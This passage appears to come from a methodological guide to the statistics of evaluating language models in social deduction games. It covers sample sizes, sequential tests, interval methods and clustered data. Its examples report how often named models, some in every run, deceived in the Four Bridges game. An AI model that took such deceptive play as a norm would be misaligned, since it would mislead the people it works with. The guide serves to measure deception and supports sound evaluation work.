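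Failures are a particular problem for deception scores. Four Bridges counts silence as deception, so a model cut off by a faulty connection could be scored as deceptive. Casey and colleagues therefore exclude any run in which the private information never reached the agent, and they judge the informed agent on everything it wrote, including text that the platform never delivered. Using only the delivered messages would have changed the classification of 13 of the 392 runs.

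A workable set of rules treats failures by the model differently from failures by the service. If the model gives invalid replies, the game counts, with a penalty fixed in advance. If the provider returns errors or the game server crashes, the researcher replays the game with the same seed, seats and opponents, up to a stated number of times. Whoever decides which case applies should see the error log but not the score. The report then gives the number of each type of failure for each model, and the main result with and without the affected games.

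Excluding runs can change some results much more than others. In one part of the flight-delay study, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's data-use rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding these ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but barely changed the spread between the averages, which went from 0.0098 to 0.0095.

### The number of games for a win or deception rate

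Suppose two models have true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, and each plays $n$ independent games. If the models were equal, the difference between their observed rates would have a standard error of about $\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed one exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. Under the true rates, the standard error is $\sqrt{[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]/n}$. For 80% power, the true difference must lie 0.84 of these standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normal variable stays above a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean 80% of the time. This gives

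$$|p_1-p_2|=1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}+0.84\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}},$$

and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The last column of the table assumes that each model plays four games on each of its own seeds, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The design effect is then 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, so the column multiplies $n$ by 1.3.

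| True rates | Games per model, independent | Games per model, four per seed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 | 2,035 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 504 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 121 |
| 50% and 80% | 39 | 51 |
| 5% and 15% | 141 | 183 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of games needed. A 10-point gap is easier to detect near 0 or 100%, where results vary less, than near 50%. Miller uses the second standard error in both places, which gives slightly smaller numbers of games (385, 91 and 36 for the 10-, 20- and 30-point gaps from 50%). Exact tests for small samples need more games than the formula gives, about 45 instead of 39 for the 30-point gap.

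With 49 runs per model, Four Bridges has 80% power to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of about 77%. That is enough to separate its most extreme models, but not those in the middle. If the true rates of Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 are the 59% and 78% that Casey and colleagues observed, a new study would need about 93 runs of each to distinguish them with the same power. *MINDGAMES* required each agent in its final round to play at least 50 games of Mafia. Fifty games give a 95% margin of error of about ±14 points for a win rate near 50%, and an agent is likely to be a mafioso in fewer than half of them.

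For any kind of score, a quick version of the formula is

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\text{sd}^2}{\text{gap}^2}$$

runs per model, where sd is the standard deviation between runs. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². A win-or-lose game has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so $4/\text{gap}^2$ is enough: 400 games for 10 points, 100 for 20.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used this approximation after running six combinations of agent and model 52 times each, and three more with a larger model. Two runs of the same combination often differed by more than the combinations' averages did. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 within a typical combination, while the averages of the six spanned only 0.0095. Detecting the gain from the larger model would take about 21 runs of each model. Telling two agents apart on the same model would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.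 With three runs of each, the combination with the lower average scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. These counts are probably too low, since the researchers applied the formula to the widest gaps they had observed. They advise choosing the number of runs needed to detect the smallest difference that would change a decision.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst runs, including in some cases at temperature zero. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, they calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36, or 18,000 task attempts. Win rates in a Werewolf tournament vary at least as much. If a model's true win rate is 50%, its observed rate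 has a standard deviation of 2.2 points over 500 independent games and 7.1 points over 49.

### Why more statements or repeats soon stop helping

Making each game longer, or replaying the same scenarios, is often easier than creating new ones. Miller's formula for repeated sampling tells a researcher how much this is worth. Suppose a study uses $n$ scenarios and plays each one $K$ times. Let $x$ be a model's true deception rate in a scenario, and $\sigma^2$ the variance between repeats of one scenario. The variance of the overall average is

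$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\operatorname{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}.$$

Repeats reduce only the second term. Miller takes the case where the rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so that $\operatorname{Var}(x)=1/12$ and $\operatorname{E}[\sigma^2]=1/6$. Playing each scenario twice reduces the variance by a third, playing it four times reduces it by half, and playing it six times reduces it by five ninths. Infinitely many repeats would reduce it by only two thirds. The table shows different ways to divide 120 games under the same assumption.

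| Scenarios | Games per scenario | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 4.6 points |
| 30 | 4 | 6.5 points |
| 10 | 12 | 9.9 points |
| 10 | unlimited | 9.1 points |

Ten scenarios played any number of times are thus less informative than 30 scenarios played four times each. For a fixed number of games, one game per scenario is always best if creating new scenarios takes no resources. If creating a scenario takes as many resources as playing $c$ games, the most efficient number of games per scenario is $\sqrt{c\operatorname{E}[\sigma^2]/\operatorname{Var}(x)}$. In Miller's example, this is four when $c = 8$. If a study's conclusions cover only the scenarios it used, the first term drops out.

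The same formula applies to statements, with games in place of scenarios and statements in place of repeats. The earlier example had 100 games with 72 statements each and an intraclass correlation of 0.05. Doubling the statements per game would reduce its margin of error from ±2.5 points to ±2.3, while doubling the number of games would reduce it to ±1.7.

When planning a study, researchers can use the design effect to convert the required number of statements into games. Detecting a difference between deception rates of 50% and 60% takes 388 independent statements per model. With a design effect of 4.55, this becomes about 1,765 statements, or 25 games. If the intraclass correlation is 0.20 instead of 0.05, the study needs 82 games. A few dozen pilot games give a rough estimate of the correlation and can therefore keep a study from being three times too small.

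### Stopping early

Checking the results as games arrive and stopping once p falls below 0.05 raises the false positive rate, because each check is another chance of a false positive. If two models are equal and a researcher tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the games, the chance that at least one of the five tests is significant is about 14%. (Five independent tests would give 23%, but these share most of their data.) With ten equally spaced tests the chance is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if the games and testing continue indefinitely. The 14% figure is calculated for normally distributed test statistics, which win rates approximate well at these sample sizes.

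*Group-sequential* limits solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, so that the total chance of a false positive stays at 5%. The researcher must fix the number of looks in advance. Pocock's limits use the same p-value every time, 0.0158 for five looks. O'Brien–Fleming limits are extremely strict at first and end close to 0.05. The table applies both sets of limits to the comparison of 50% with 60% at 80% power, and includes the observed difference that would end the study at each look.

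| Look | Pocock: games per model | Difference needed (p < 0.0158) | O'Brien–Fleming: games per model | p-value needed | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17.3 points | 80 | 0.000005 | 35.9 points |
| 2 | 192 | 12.3 points | 160 | 0.0013 | 17.9 points |
| 3 | 288 | 10.0 points | 240 | 0.0084 | 12.0 points |
| 4 | 384 | 8.7 points | 320 | 0.023 | 9.0 points |
| 5 | 480 | 7.7 points | 400 | 0.041 | 7.2 points |

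A single test at the end needs 388 games per model. If the 10-point difference is real, a study using either set of limits stops after 310 to 320 games on average, nearly a fifth fewer. If there is no difference, the average is about 465 games with Pocock's limits and 395 with O'Brien–Fleming. O'Brien–Fleming limits are the better default because they add only about seven games when the models are equal. Pocock's are worth the extra games only when a researcher expects a large difference and wants to find it quickly. With either method, the looks should come at the end of complete blocks, and a study that stops early will tend to overstate the difference.

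An *always-valid* test allows any number of looks and needs no maximum. One version suits Werewolf games played in duplicate. Each deal gives a pair of games, with the models swapping sides in between. If each model wins one game, the pair is a draw and drops out. In a decisive pair one model wins both games, and if the models are equal, each is equally likely to be that model. After $n$ decisive pairs, of which model A has won $a$, the researcher computes

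$$E=\frac{2^n}{(n+1)\binom{n}{a}}$$

and declares a difference as soon as $E$ reaches 20.

The number $E$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets that one model is better. If the models are equal, every bet is fair, and a gambler who makes only fair bets and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The chance of a false positive is therefore at most 5%, however often the researcher checks the results. This limit holds only if the pairs are independent, so a researcher should not reuse deals.

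In exchange, the always-valid test requires a more lopsided score. After 20 decisive pairs, a score of 15 to 5 would be significant in a single planned test, but the always-valid test requires 17 to 3. After 100 decisive pairs, the single test requires 61 to 39 and the always-valid test requires 66 to 34. Suppose model A wins 70% of decisive pairs, which corresponds to winning about 60% of its games against model B. A single test needs about 47 decisive pairs for 80% power, or about 180 games, since roughly half of all pairs are decisive. The always-valid test may need up to 100 decisive pairs, or about 390 games, to reach the same power, but more than half of such comparisons would stop by 60 decisive pairs, or about 230 games.

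Such a test is most useful when nobody can fix the number of games in advance. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave every pair of models the same number of games, and note that this wastes games on lopsided pairings while close ones need more. They propose a scheduler that would assign new games where the ranking is still uncertain. Because it would use the results after every batch, ordinary p-values and confidence intervals would no longer have their stated error rates.

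## Comparing two models on win or deception rates

When each game gives a yes-or-no result, such as a win or a run that the judges label deceptive, the results of two models fit in a table of four numbers. For separate games, the numbers are each model's successes and failures. For matched games, which need a different test, they are the numbers of pairs in which both models succeeded, only the first did, only the second did, or neither did. The methods for both designs assume that the games (or matched pairs) are independent and that the labels are correct.

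### Fisher's exact test

Suppose model A wins 7 of 10 games as the werewolves and model B wins 4 of 10 against the same village players, with a new seed for every game. Fisher's exact test takes the total as given: 11 wins in 20 games. If the models are equally good, those 11 wins could have fallen on any 11 of the 20 games with equal probability. The probability that exactly $a$ of them are A's is therefore the number of ways to pick $a$ of A's games and $11-a$ of B's, divided by the number of ways to pick 11 games out of 20:

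$$P(a)=\frac{\binom{10}{a}\binom{10}{11-a}}{\binom{20}{11}}.$$

The formula does not include the models' true win rate, so nobody has to estimate it. A wins 7 or more games with probability 0.185. An equally large gap in B's favor, where A wins 4 or fewer, has the same probability, so p = 0.185 + 0.185 = 0.37. If two equal models won 11 games between them, their win rates would differ by 30 points or more in over a third of such studies.

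With ten games each, Fisher's test requires a much larger gap. If A wins all ten games, B can win at most five for the difference to be significant (p = 0.033). If A wins nine, B can win at most three (p = 0.020), and if A wins eight, at most two (p = 0.023). If A's true win rate is 70% and B's is 40%, which is a large difference for these tournaments, ten games each would give a significant result only 12% of the time.

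### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

Part of this weakness comes from the test rather than the small sample. With 11 total wins, only ten splits are possible, and the p-value jumps from 0.070 at 8–3 to 0.005 at 9–2, so only a split of 9–2 or wider is significant at the 0.05 level. Similar jumps occur at other totals. As a result, with ten games each, Fisher's test gives a significant result for models with equal win rates in at most 1.3% of studies, below the 5% that the threshold allows.

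Two less conservative tests fix only what the researcher fixed, which is the number of games per model, and let the total number of wins vary. Boschloo's test works like this:

1. List all 121 possible results, from 0–0 to 10–10, and calculate Fisher's p-value for each.
2. Keep the results whose p-value is no larger than that of the observed result. For 7–4, these are the results with p of 0.37 or less.
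3. Assume that both models have the same true win rate, say 50%, and add up the probabilities of the results kept. At 50% the sum is 0.263.
4. Repeat this for every possible common win rate and take the largest sum as the p-value.

For 7–4 the largest sum is the one at 50%, so p = 0.26. Barnard's test follows the same steps but ranks the results by

$$z=\frac{\hat p_A-\hat p_B}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}},$$

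the difference divided by its estimated standard error, where $\bar p$ is the win rate of both models together. It also gives 0.26 here. The two tests usually agree closely, and the Python library SciPy includes both.

| A's wins out of 10 | Most wins B can have, Fisher | Most wins B can have, Boschloo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 (p = 0.033) | 6 (p = 0.042) |
| 9 | 3 (p = 0.020) | 4 (p = 0.023) |
| 8 | 2 (p = 0.023) | 3 (p = 0.041) |
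| 7 | 1 (p = 0.020) | 2 (p = 0.041) |

Allowing B one extra win doubles the power in the example of 70% against 40%, from 12% to 25%, and the false positive rate still stays below 5% whatever the true win rate. Boschloo's p-value can never exceed Fisher's, so when the number of games per model is planned in advance, there is little reason to prefer Fisher's test, except that more readers know it. Even with Boschloo's test, three out of four studies with ten games per model would miss this 30-point gap.

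### An interval for the difference

Four Bridges gives a real pair of models with more data. GLM-5.2 deceived in 38 of its 49 runs as the informed agent, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 24 of 49. Together they deceived in 62 of 98 runs, so equal models would be expected to have 31 each, and GLM-5.2 had seven more than that. Casey and colleagues report p = 0.006 from Fisher's test. (They tested all 28 pairs of models, and this result does not survive a correction for that many tests.)

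Each of the two models also had five runs with both honest and deceptive behavior. Counting these runs as deceptive leaves the difference at 29 percentage points and lowers the p-value to 0.003.

To say how large the true difference might be, one can start from an interval for each model. The Wilson interval contains every rate $\theta$ that lies close enough to the observed rate $\hat p$:

$$|\hat p-\theta|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}.$$

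The usual normal interval replaces $\theta$ with $\hat p$ under the square root. This makes it easier to calculate, but it uses the spread expected at the observed rate to test every possible rate. Solving Wilson's inequality gives intervals of 64% to 87% for GLM-5.2 and 36% to 63% for Luna.

*Newcombe's interval* combines the two. Call the limits for model A $l_A$ and $u_A$, those for model B $l_B$ and $u_B$, and the observed difference $d=\hat p_A-\hat p_B$. The interval runs from

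$$d-\sqrt{(\hat p_A-l_A)^2+(u_B-\hat p_B)^2}\quad\text{to}\quad d+\sqrt{(u_A-\hat p_A)^2+(\hat p_B-l_B)^2}.$$

The true difference is smaller than the observed one if A's true rate is lower than observed or B's is higher, so the lower limit uses A's distance downwards and B's distance upwards. The two distances are combined as the square root of the sum of their squares because both errors are unlikely to be large at once. Here the distances are 13.4 and 13.6 points, which combine to 19.1, so the lower limit is 28.6 − 19.1 = 9.5 points. The full interval runs from about 9 to 45 points. GLM-5.2 may be only slightly more deceptive than Luna in this game or almost twice as deceptive, a range that the p-value of 0.006 does not show.

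A Bayesian analysis answers the same question with a credible interval. In the *Beta-Bernoulli* model, each run is a yes-or-no event with an unknown rate. With a flat prior, the probability distribution for the rate after $k$ deceptive runs out of $n$ is a Beta distribution,

$$\theta\mid k\sim\text{Beta}(1+k,\;1+n-k).$$

The posterior distributions of the true rates are Beta(39, 12) for GLM-5.2 and Beta(25, 26) for Luna. A computer draws a few thousand rates from each distribution, subtracts them in pairs, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this method for small samples and includes code for it that takes only a few lines. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, says that averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed.) The credible interval for this pair is 9 to 45 points,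 the same as Newcombe's after rounding. Based on the same draws, the probability that GLM-5.2's true rate is higher is about 99.8%.

For the ten-game example, Newcombe's interval runs from −12 to 60 points and the credible interval from −13 to 60. The probability that A is the better werewolf is 90%, which leaves a 0.10 probability that A is not better. Fisher's p-value of 0.37 covers both directions, so the comparable figure is half of it, 0.185. The remaining gap comes from the prior. Bowyer and colleagues, drawing on a 1969 proof by Altham, explain that half of Fisher's p-value is exactly the probability that A is not better under a prior biased against the claim that A is better. Instead of being flat, this prior gives A one imaginary loss and B one imaginary win before the first game. These two imaginary games affect the result considerably when there are 20 real games, but very little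 when there are 98.

### Rates of 0% and 100%

Three models, including Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, deceived in all 49 of their runs. For these models, the usual normal interval has zero width, while Wilson's inequality reduces to $\theta\ge n/(n+3.84)$, which gives the lower bound of 93%. The Beta-Bernoulli interval runs from 92.9% to 99.9%. Because it cuts 2.5% of the probability off each end, it excludes 100%, the true rate for a model that always deceives. Taking the most probable 95% of the distribution gives 94% to 100%, which is more sensible when every run has the same result.

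The same problem affects intervals for the difference between two models. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 have the same observed rate over 49 runs each, and the normal interval for their difference runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that they are certain to be equally deceptive. Newcombe's interval runs from −7 to 7 percentage points.

The difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which deceived in 44 of 49 runs, is less clear. Fisher's test gives p = 0.056, so Casey and colleagues put the two models in the same group. But Boschloo's test gives a p-value below 0.05, and Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from 1 to 22 percentage points. A researcher who ran all three methods and then picked one could report either a significant difference or no significant difference, so the researcher needs to choose the method before collecting the data. These two models also show why checking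 by eye whether two separate intervals overlap is a bad test. Sol's interval (78% to 96%) overlaps Opus's (93% to 100%), yet the interval for their difference excludes zero.

### McNemar's test for matched games

Fisher's, Barnard's and Boschloo's tests assume that the two models' results are independent. Matched games violate this assumption because a deal that favors the werewolves helps both models. McNemar's test accounts for the matching by using only the *discordant* pairs, in which one model wins and the other loses on the same deal. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to win a discordant pair. Pairs that both models win or both lose don't show which model is better.

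If $b$ discordant pairs favor A and $c$ favor B, the exact version calculates the probability that $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly. When all of five discordant pairs favor the same model, p = 0.0625, so a significant result requires at least six. The *mid-p* version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value for five out of five to 0.031. This compensates for the jumps between possible p-values, much as Boschloo's test does. The mid-p version does not guarantee that the false positive rate stays below 5%, but the rate rarely exceeds that limit by much.

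Matching would not have made the difference in the ten-game example statistically significant. If both models had played the same ten deals and won 7 and 4, the discordant pairs could have split anywhere from 3–0 to 6–3, giving an exact p-value between 0.25 and 0.51.

For larger numbers of pairs, researchers often use an approximation with a continuity correction,

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

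which is significant at the 5% level above 3.84.

The interval for matched games depends on the correlation $\phi$ between the two models' results across deals. Newcombe's paired interval is calculated with the two formulas above, except that $2\phi$ times the product of the two distances is subtracted inside each square root. A positive correlation makes the interval narrower, and a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged.

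### Two hundred matched games of Werewolf

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare one model under two conditions. DeepSeek's chat model played all nine seats in each game of Werewolf: three werewolves, a seer, a witch, a hunter and three villagers. In one condition, software used the events visible to each player to estimate how likely every other player was to hold each role, and added its main suspects to the player's prompt. In the other, the prompt had the same structure but no estimates. Both conditions used the same 200 seeds.

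The village won 20.5% of games without the estimates and 39.0% with them. Gao and colleagues report a McNemar chi-squared of 16.4, with 58 seeds on which the village won only with the estimates and 21 on which it won only without them. The difference of 37 matches the win rates, which imply 78 and 41 wins, and the chi-squared matches the test with continuity correction, since 36² / 79 = 16.4. These counts also imply that the village won both games on 20 seeds and neither on 101.

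| | Village won without estimates | Village lost without estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Village won with estimates | 20 | 58 |
| Village lost with estimates | 21 | 101 |

The exact p-value is about 0.00004, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The size of the effect is much less certain, with Newcombe's paired interval running from 10.0 to 26.6 points.

Matching barely helped. The correlation across seeds is

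$$\phi=\frac{20\times101-58\times21}{\sqrt{41\times159\times78\times122}}=0.10,$$

and an analysis that ignored the pairing would have given an interval from 9.6 to 27.0 points. The gain in precision is worth only about 22 extra games per condition, as one would expect when most of the randomness comes from the play and not from the deal.

To investigate the cause of the improvement, Gao and colleagues also ran 150 games in which only the village side received the estimates and 150 in which only the werewolves did. The village won 25.3% of the first set and 31.3% of the second, which they take as evidence that the estimates do not simply help whoever holds them. This evidence is weak, because the 6-point difference has an interval from −4 to 16 points and Fisher's test gives p of about 0.3. Comparing the village-only games with those in which everybody had the estimates gives better evidence.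 The village's win rate was higher when the werewolves had the estimates too, at 39.0% compared with 25.3%, and the interval for the difference runs from 4 to 23 points. Werewolves who received the estimates seem to have played worse, or at least in a way that helped the village.

The study also shows how the choice of denominator affects Fisher's test. The witch can poison a player, which is a mistake if the victim is on the village side. Without the estimates, 22 of 29 poisonings were mistakes, and with them, 4 of 11 were (p = 0.03). But the witch used poison less often when she had the estimates, so the two sets of poisonings probably happened in different kinds of situation and are not directly comparable. Counting mistakes over all games avoids this problem and gives stronger evidence of a difference, with 22 in 200 games without the estimates and 4 in 200 with them (p < 0.001).

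In another matched experiment, Gao and colleagues tried a prompt that pressed players harder to follow the estimates. They report village win rates of 41.2% and 36.2% over 80 games per condition but no count of discordant pairs, so readers cannot run McNemar's test. Papers on matched games should report all four cells of the 2×2 table of paired outcomes.

### The dispute over normal-theory error bars

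For the pairs of models above, the simplest method would often have done just as well. Miller recommends the normal interval for evaluations in general: take the difference between two averages, calculate its standard error, and add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. For separate games,

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2},$$

and for matched games one calculates the standard error directly from the differences within pairs. Applied to GLM-5.2 and Luna, this gives 10 to 47 points instead of Newcombe's 9 to 45. Applied to Gao and colleagues' 200 pairs, it gives 10.2 to 26.8 points.

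Miller favors methods based on the central limit theorem because they are general. The theorem covers any score with a finite variance, so one formula works for wins, fractional scores and ratings, and it extends to paired and clustered data. If two laboratories each publish an average and a standard error, a third party can test the difference without seeing any individual results. Miller also thinks the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed results, is unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. He states that all of this depends on having a large number of questions. His examples have from 164 to almost 10,000 questions, while a deception game often has a few dozen results per model.

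Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to test smaller samples. In each experiment they drew 100 true success rates, generated 200 datasets for each rate at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and measured each method's coverage. Across five random seeds, coverage varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

For a single model, with true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than they should. With 100 results, the nominal 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The shortfall grows quickly as the sample shrinks, and an exact calculation for the same design with ten results gives 77%. The Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals kept their nominal coverage at every sample size. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which inverts an exact binomial test, contained the true rate too often because it is wider than necessary.

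When the rates of two models were drawn independently, the normal interval for their difference again contained the true difference far less often than it should in small samples, while the Bayesian interval had the right coverage throughout. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multipliers of Student's t-distribution improved coverage but made the intervals too wide to be useful, at more than 100 percentage points for the smallest samples.

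For two paired models, the researchers gave the results a correlation that was usually positive, as one would expect when both models face the same questions. The paired normal interval and the bootstrap fell well short in small samples. A Bayesian interval that allowed for the correlation did best, and one that ignored it was a reasonable substitute. (A further experiment with clustered questions concerns dependence within games.)

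One objection to these results is that the main simulation drew its rates from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian intervals used as their prior. When the two match, Bayes' theorem guarantees that 95% credible intervals contain the true value 95% of the time on average, so this simulation could not have shown poor average coverage.

Bowyer and colleagues also tested the Bayesian intervals when the prior did not match the data. They kept the flat prior but drew the true rates from distributions centered near 50%, 83% or 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, which is safer than being too narrow, and they improved quickly with more data. Their coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal intervals. Results were much the same when the researchers fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95% and generated 3,000 datasets for each. For pairs of models, they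 fixed the gap between the true rates at 0, 3 or 8 percentage points. In matched data, the Bayesian and normal intervals performed about equally well when there was no gap, and the Bayesian ones were more robust when there was a gap.

For one model with a fixed rate, the interval's coverage is the sum of the binomial probabilities of all results whose interval contains the true rate, so checking it doesn't require simulation.

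| Games | True rate | Normal | Wilson | Beta-Bernoulli, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| 20 | 80% | 92.1% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| 20 | 95% | 63.9% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 95% | 87.7% | 96.6% | 96.6% |

These rates were chosen without using a prior, and the normal interval still does badly at a rate of 95%, even with 100 games. At a rate of 50%, it is fine with only 20 games. Whether the interval is safe therefore depends on the rate as well as the number of games, which is why Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a threshold. Werewolf win rates are mostly in the range where the normal interval works tolerably, but many of the deception rates in Four Bridges are outside it.

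The Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli columns of the table are also identical, so the dispute is not really between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statistics. Both methods pull the observed rate towards 50% before measuring the uncertainty. The flat prior acts like one extra success and one extra failure, and the Wilson interval is centred on the rate after adding about two of each.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Bayesian method for differences, partly because they consider Newcombe's interval hard to implement and missing from standard libraries. However, the Python package statsmodels provides Newcombe's interval, and coding it takes a few lines once you have the Wilson limits. Their simulations did not include it, so their results do not show that the Bayesian interval is better than Newcombe's.

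Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept normal intervals for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but recommend the alternatives because they perform no worse on large samples and take no more effort. The longest calculation in their study took a fifth of a second, far less time than playing one game. For comparing two models over 10 to 200 games, Newcombe's interval or the Beta-Bernoulli posterior is the better default. Miller's formula is still useful for quickly checking published averages, as long as neither rate is close to 0 or 100%.

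## Testing when observations within games are correlated

A deception score usually comes from many statements per game, but the tests for win rates assume one independent result per game. Suppose models A and B each play four games, and a judge labels 30 statements in each game. A makes 24, 22, 20 and 15 deceptive statements, and B makes 17, 14, 10 and 6. In total, A deceives in 81 of 120 statements (67.5%) and B in 47 of 120 (39.2%), a difference of 28.3 percentage points.

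| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 independent statements | 6.2 points | 16 to 40 points | 0.000005 |
| Clustered standard error, uncorrected | 8.9 points | 11 to 46 points | 0.0014 |
| One value per game, t-test | 10.3 points | 3 to 53 points | 0.033 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | – | – | 0.039 |
| Permutation of whole games | – | −7 to 60 points | 0.057 |

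The analysis in the top row is wrong because it treats statements within a game as independent. A's share of deceptive statements ranges from 50% to 80% across its games and B's from 20% to 57%, which is more variation than 30 independent statements per game would usually produce. The other analyses all allow for this extra variation, but they make different assumptions, which affect the result when there are only four games per model.

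### One value per game

The simplest remedy is to calculate each game's share of deceptive statements and compare the two sets of shares with a t-test:

$$t=\frac{\bar y_A-\bar y_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/G_A+s_B^2/G_B}},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average share, $s$ is the standard deviation of the shares and $G$ is the number of games. In the example, $s$ is 12.9 points for A and 16.0 for B, so $t$ = 2.76. With eight games and two averages, the test has six degrees of freedom, and p = 0.033.

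This test does not require an estimate of the intraclass correlation, because the variation between games already reflects any dependence within them. The test assumes that the games are independent and that the shares are roughly normally distributed. It can be used with very few games but loses most of its power. With two games per model, the difference must exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant.

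Averaging by game also gives every game equal weight. If a model lies at a higher rate in long games, its average lie rate per game will be lower than its lie rate over all statements, so the researcher should decide beforehand which rate the claim is about.

A study of the game Avalon shows how the choice of unit of analysis can change a conclusion. In Avalon, a hidden Evil team tries to sabotage the quests of a Good team. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) built GRAIL, an agent that plays only on the Good side. It uses a probabilistic model to estimate who is Evil and a language model to write messages. The researchers compared three sizes of GRAIL with three sizes of a rival agent based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In 40 games for each size of each agent, they used GPT-4.1 to flag messages that contradicted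 the record of the game.

They report that GRAIL made fewer such errors at every size. At 70 billion parameters, the judge flagged 17.0% of GRAIL's 1,137 messages and 20.5% of the rival's 857. If the messages were independent, this difference would have a p-value of 0.04. But the published standard errors are about 1.6 and 1.5 times as large as independent messages would give, which suggests the researchers calculated them across games. With those standard errors, p is about 0.2. The differences at the other two sizes remain significant.

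These standard errors also give a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation for messages in a real social deduction game. If they come from differences between games, the correlation is between 0.04 and 0.08 for all six agents, close to the 0.05 assumed earlier for WOLF. Lies may have a different correlation from factual errors, but this estimate is a better starting point for planning than a guess.

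### Ratings that share a game

Rahimirad and colleagues also tested GRAIL with 44 human players in 15 sessions. Each session had one game with three GRAIL agents and one with three agents based on OpenAI's o4-mini, and the order alternated between sessions. Two people played Evil and one played Good alongside the agents, except in one session where the Good player was absent. After each game, the players rated the others on the Good team from 1 to 5 for their contribution and for how helpful their comments were.

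One person's ratings of three identical agents are not independent, so the researchers averaged them into one composite. This left 44 composites for each type of agent, 30 from Evil players and 14 from Good players. A one-tailed t-test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, gave p = 0.0005 when comparing the helpfulness of GRAIL's comments with that of the o4-mini agents' comments. A t-test on the published averages gives nearly the same value if it treats the two sets of 44 as independent.

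The composites from one game are not independent, because the players read the same messages and saw the same team win. GRAIL's team won 10 of its 15 games and the o4-mini team won 4, and people may well rate the Good players higher after a win. This makes composites from the same game resemble each other, which makes the p-value too small. However, the same people rated both types of agent. Someone who rates everybody highly adds noise to a comparison of two separate groups but not to a comparison within each person, so ignoring the pairing tends to make the p-value too large.

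Reducing each session to one value solves both problems. A researcher can subtract the o4-mini agents' average composite from GRAIL's in each session, then test whether the 15 differences average zero. The published tables do not include results by session, but they allow a rough check. If the composites within each game had an intraclass correlation of 0.5 and pairing gave no benefit, the one-tailed p-value would be about 0.01. Even if the raters in each game agreed perfectly, it would be about 0.03.

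GRAIL's advantage over the o4-mini agents is therefore fairly secure, unlike its advantage over human players. The reported p-value for the helpfulness of comments, which isn't adjusted for shared games, is 0.035 one-tailed, or 0.07 two-tailed. Evil players gave GRAIL an average rating of 3.88 and the human Good players 3.57, and an unpaired t-test on these averages gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.10.

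### Shuffling the labels of whole games

A permutation test does not assume normality. If the two models deceive equally often, it makes no difference which four of the eight games are labeled A. The test tries every possible assignment of labels and counts how many give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

There are $\binom{8}{4}=70$ ways to choose A's games in the example. Two give A 81 or more deceptive statements, and another two give B at least that many, so p = 4/70 = 0.057. The labels must be shuffled between whole games, because shuffling them among the 240 statements would again assume that statements are independent.

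The shuffling must also follow the schedule. In matched games, labels can swap only within a pair, and in a blocked schedule they can move only within a block. If the researcher assigned the models to games at random, the test is valid without any assumption about how the data are distributed.

The number of assignments limits how small the p-value can be:

| Design | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
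|---|---|---|
| 3 games against 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 games against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 games against 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
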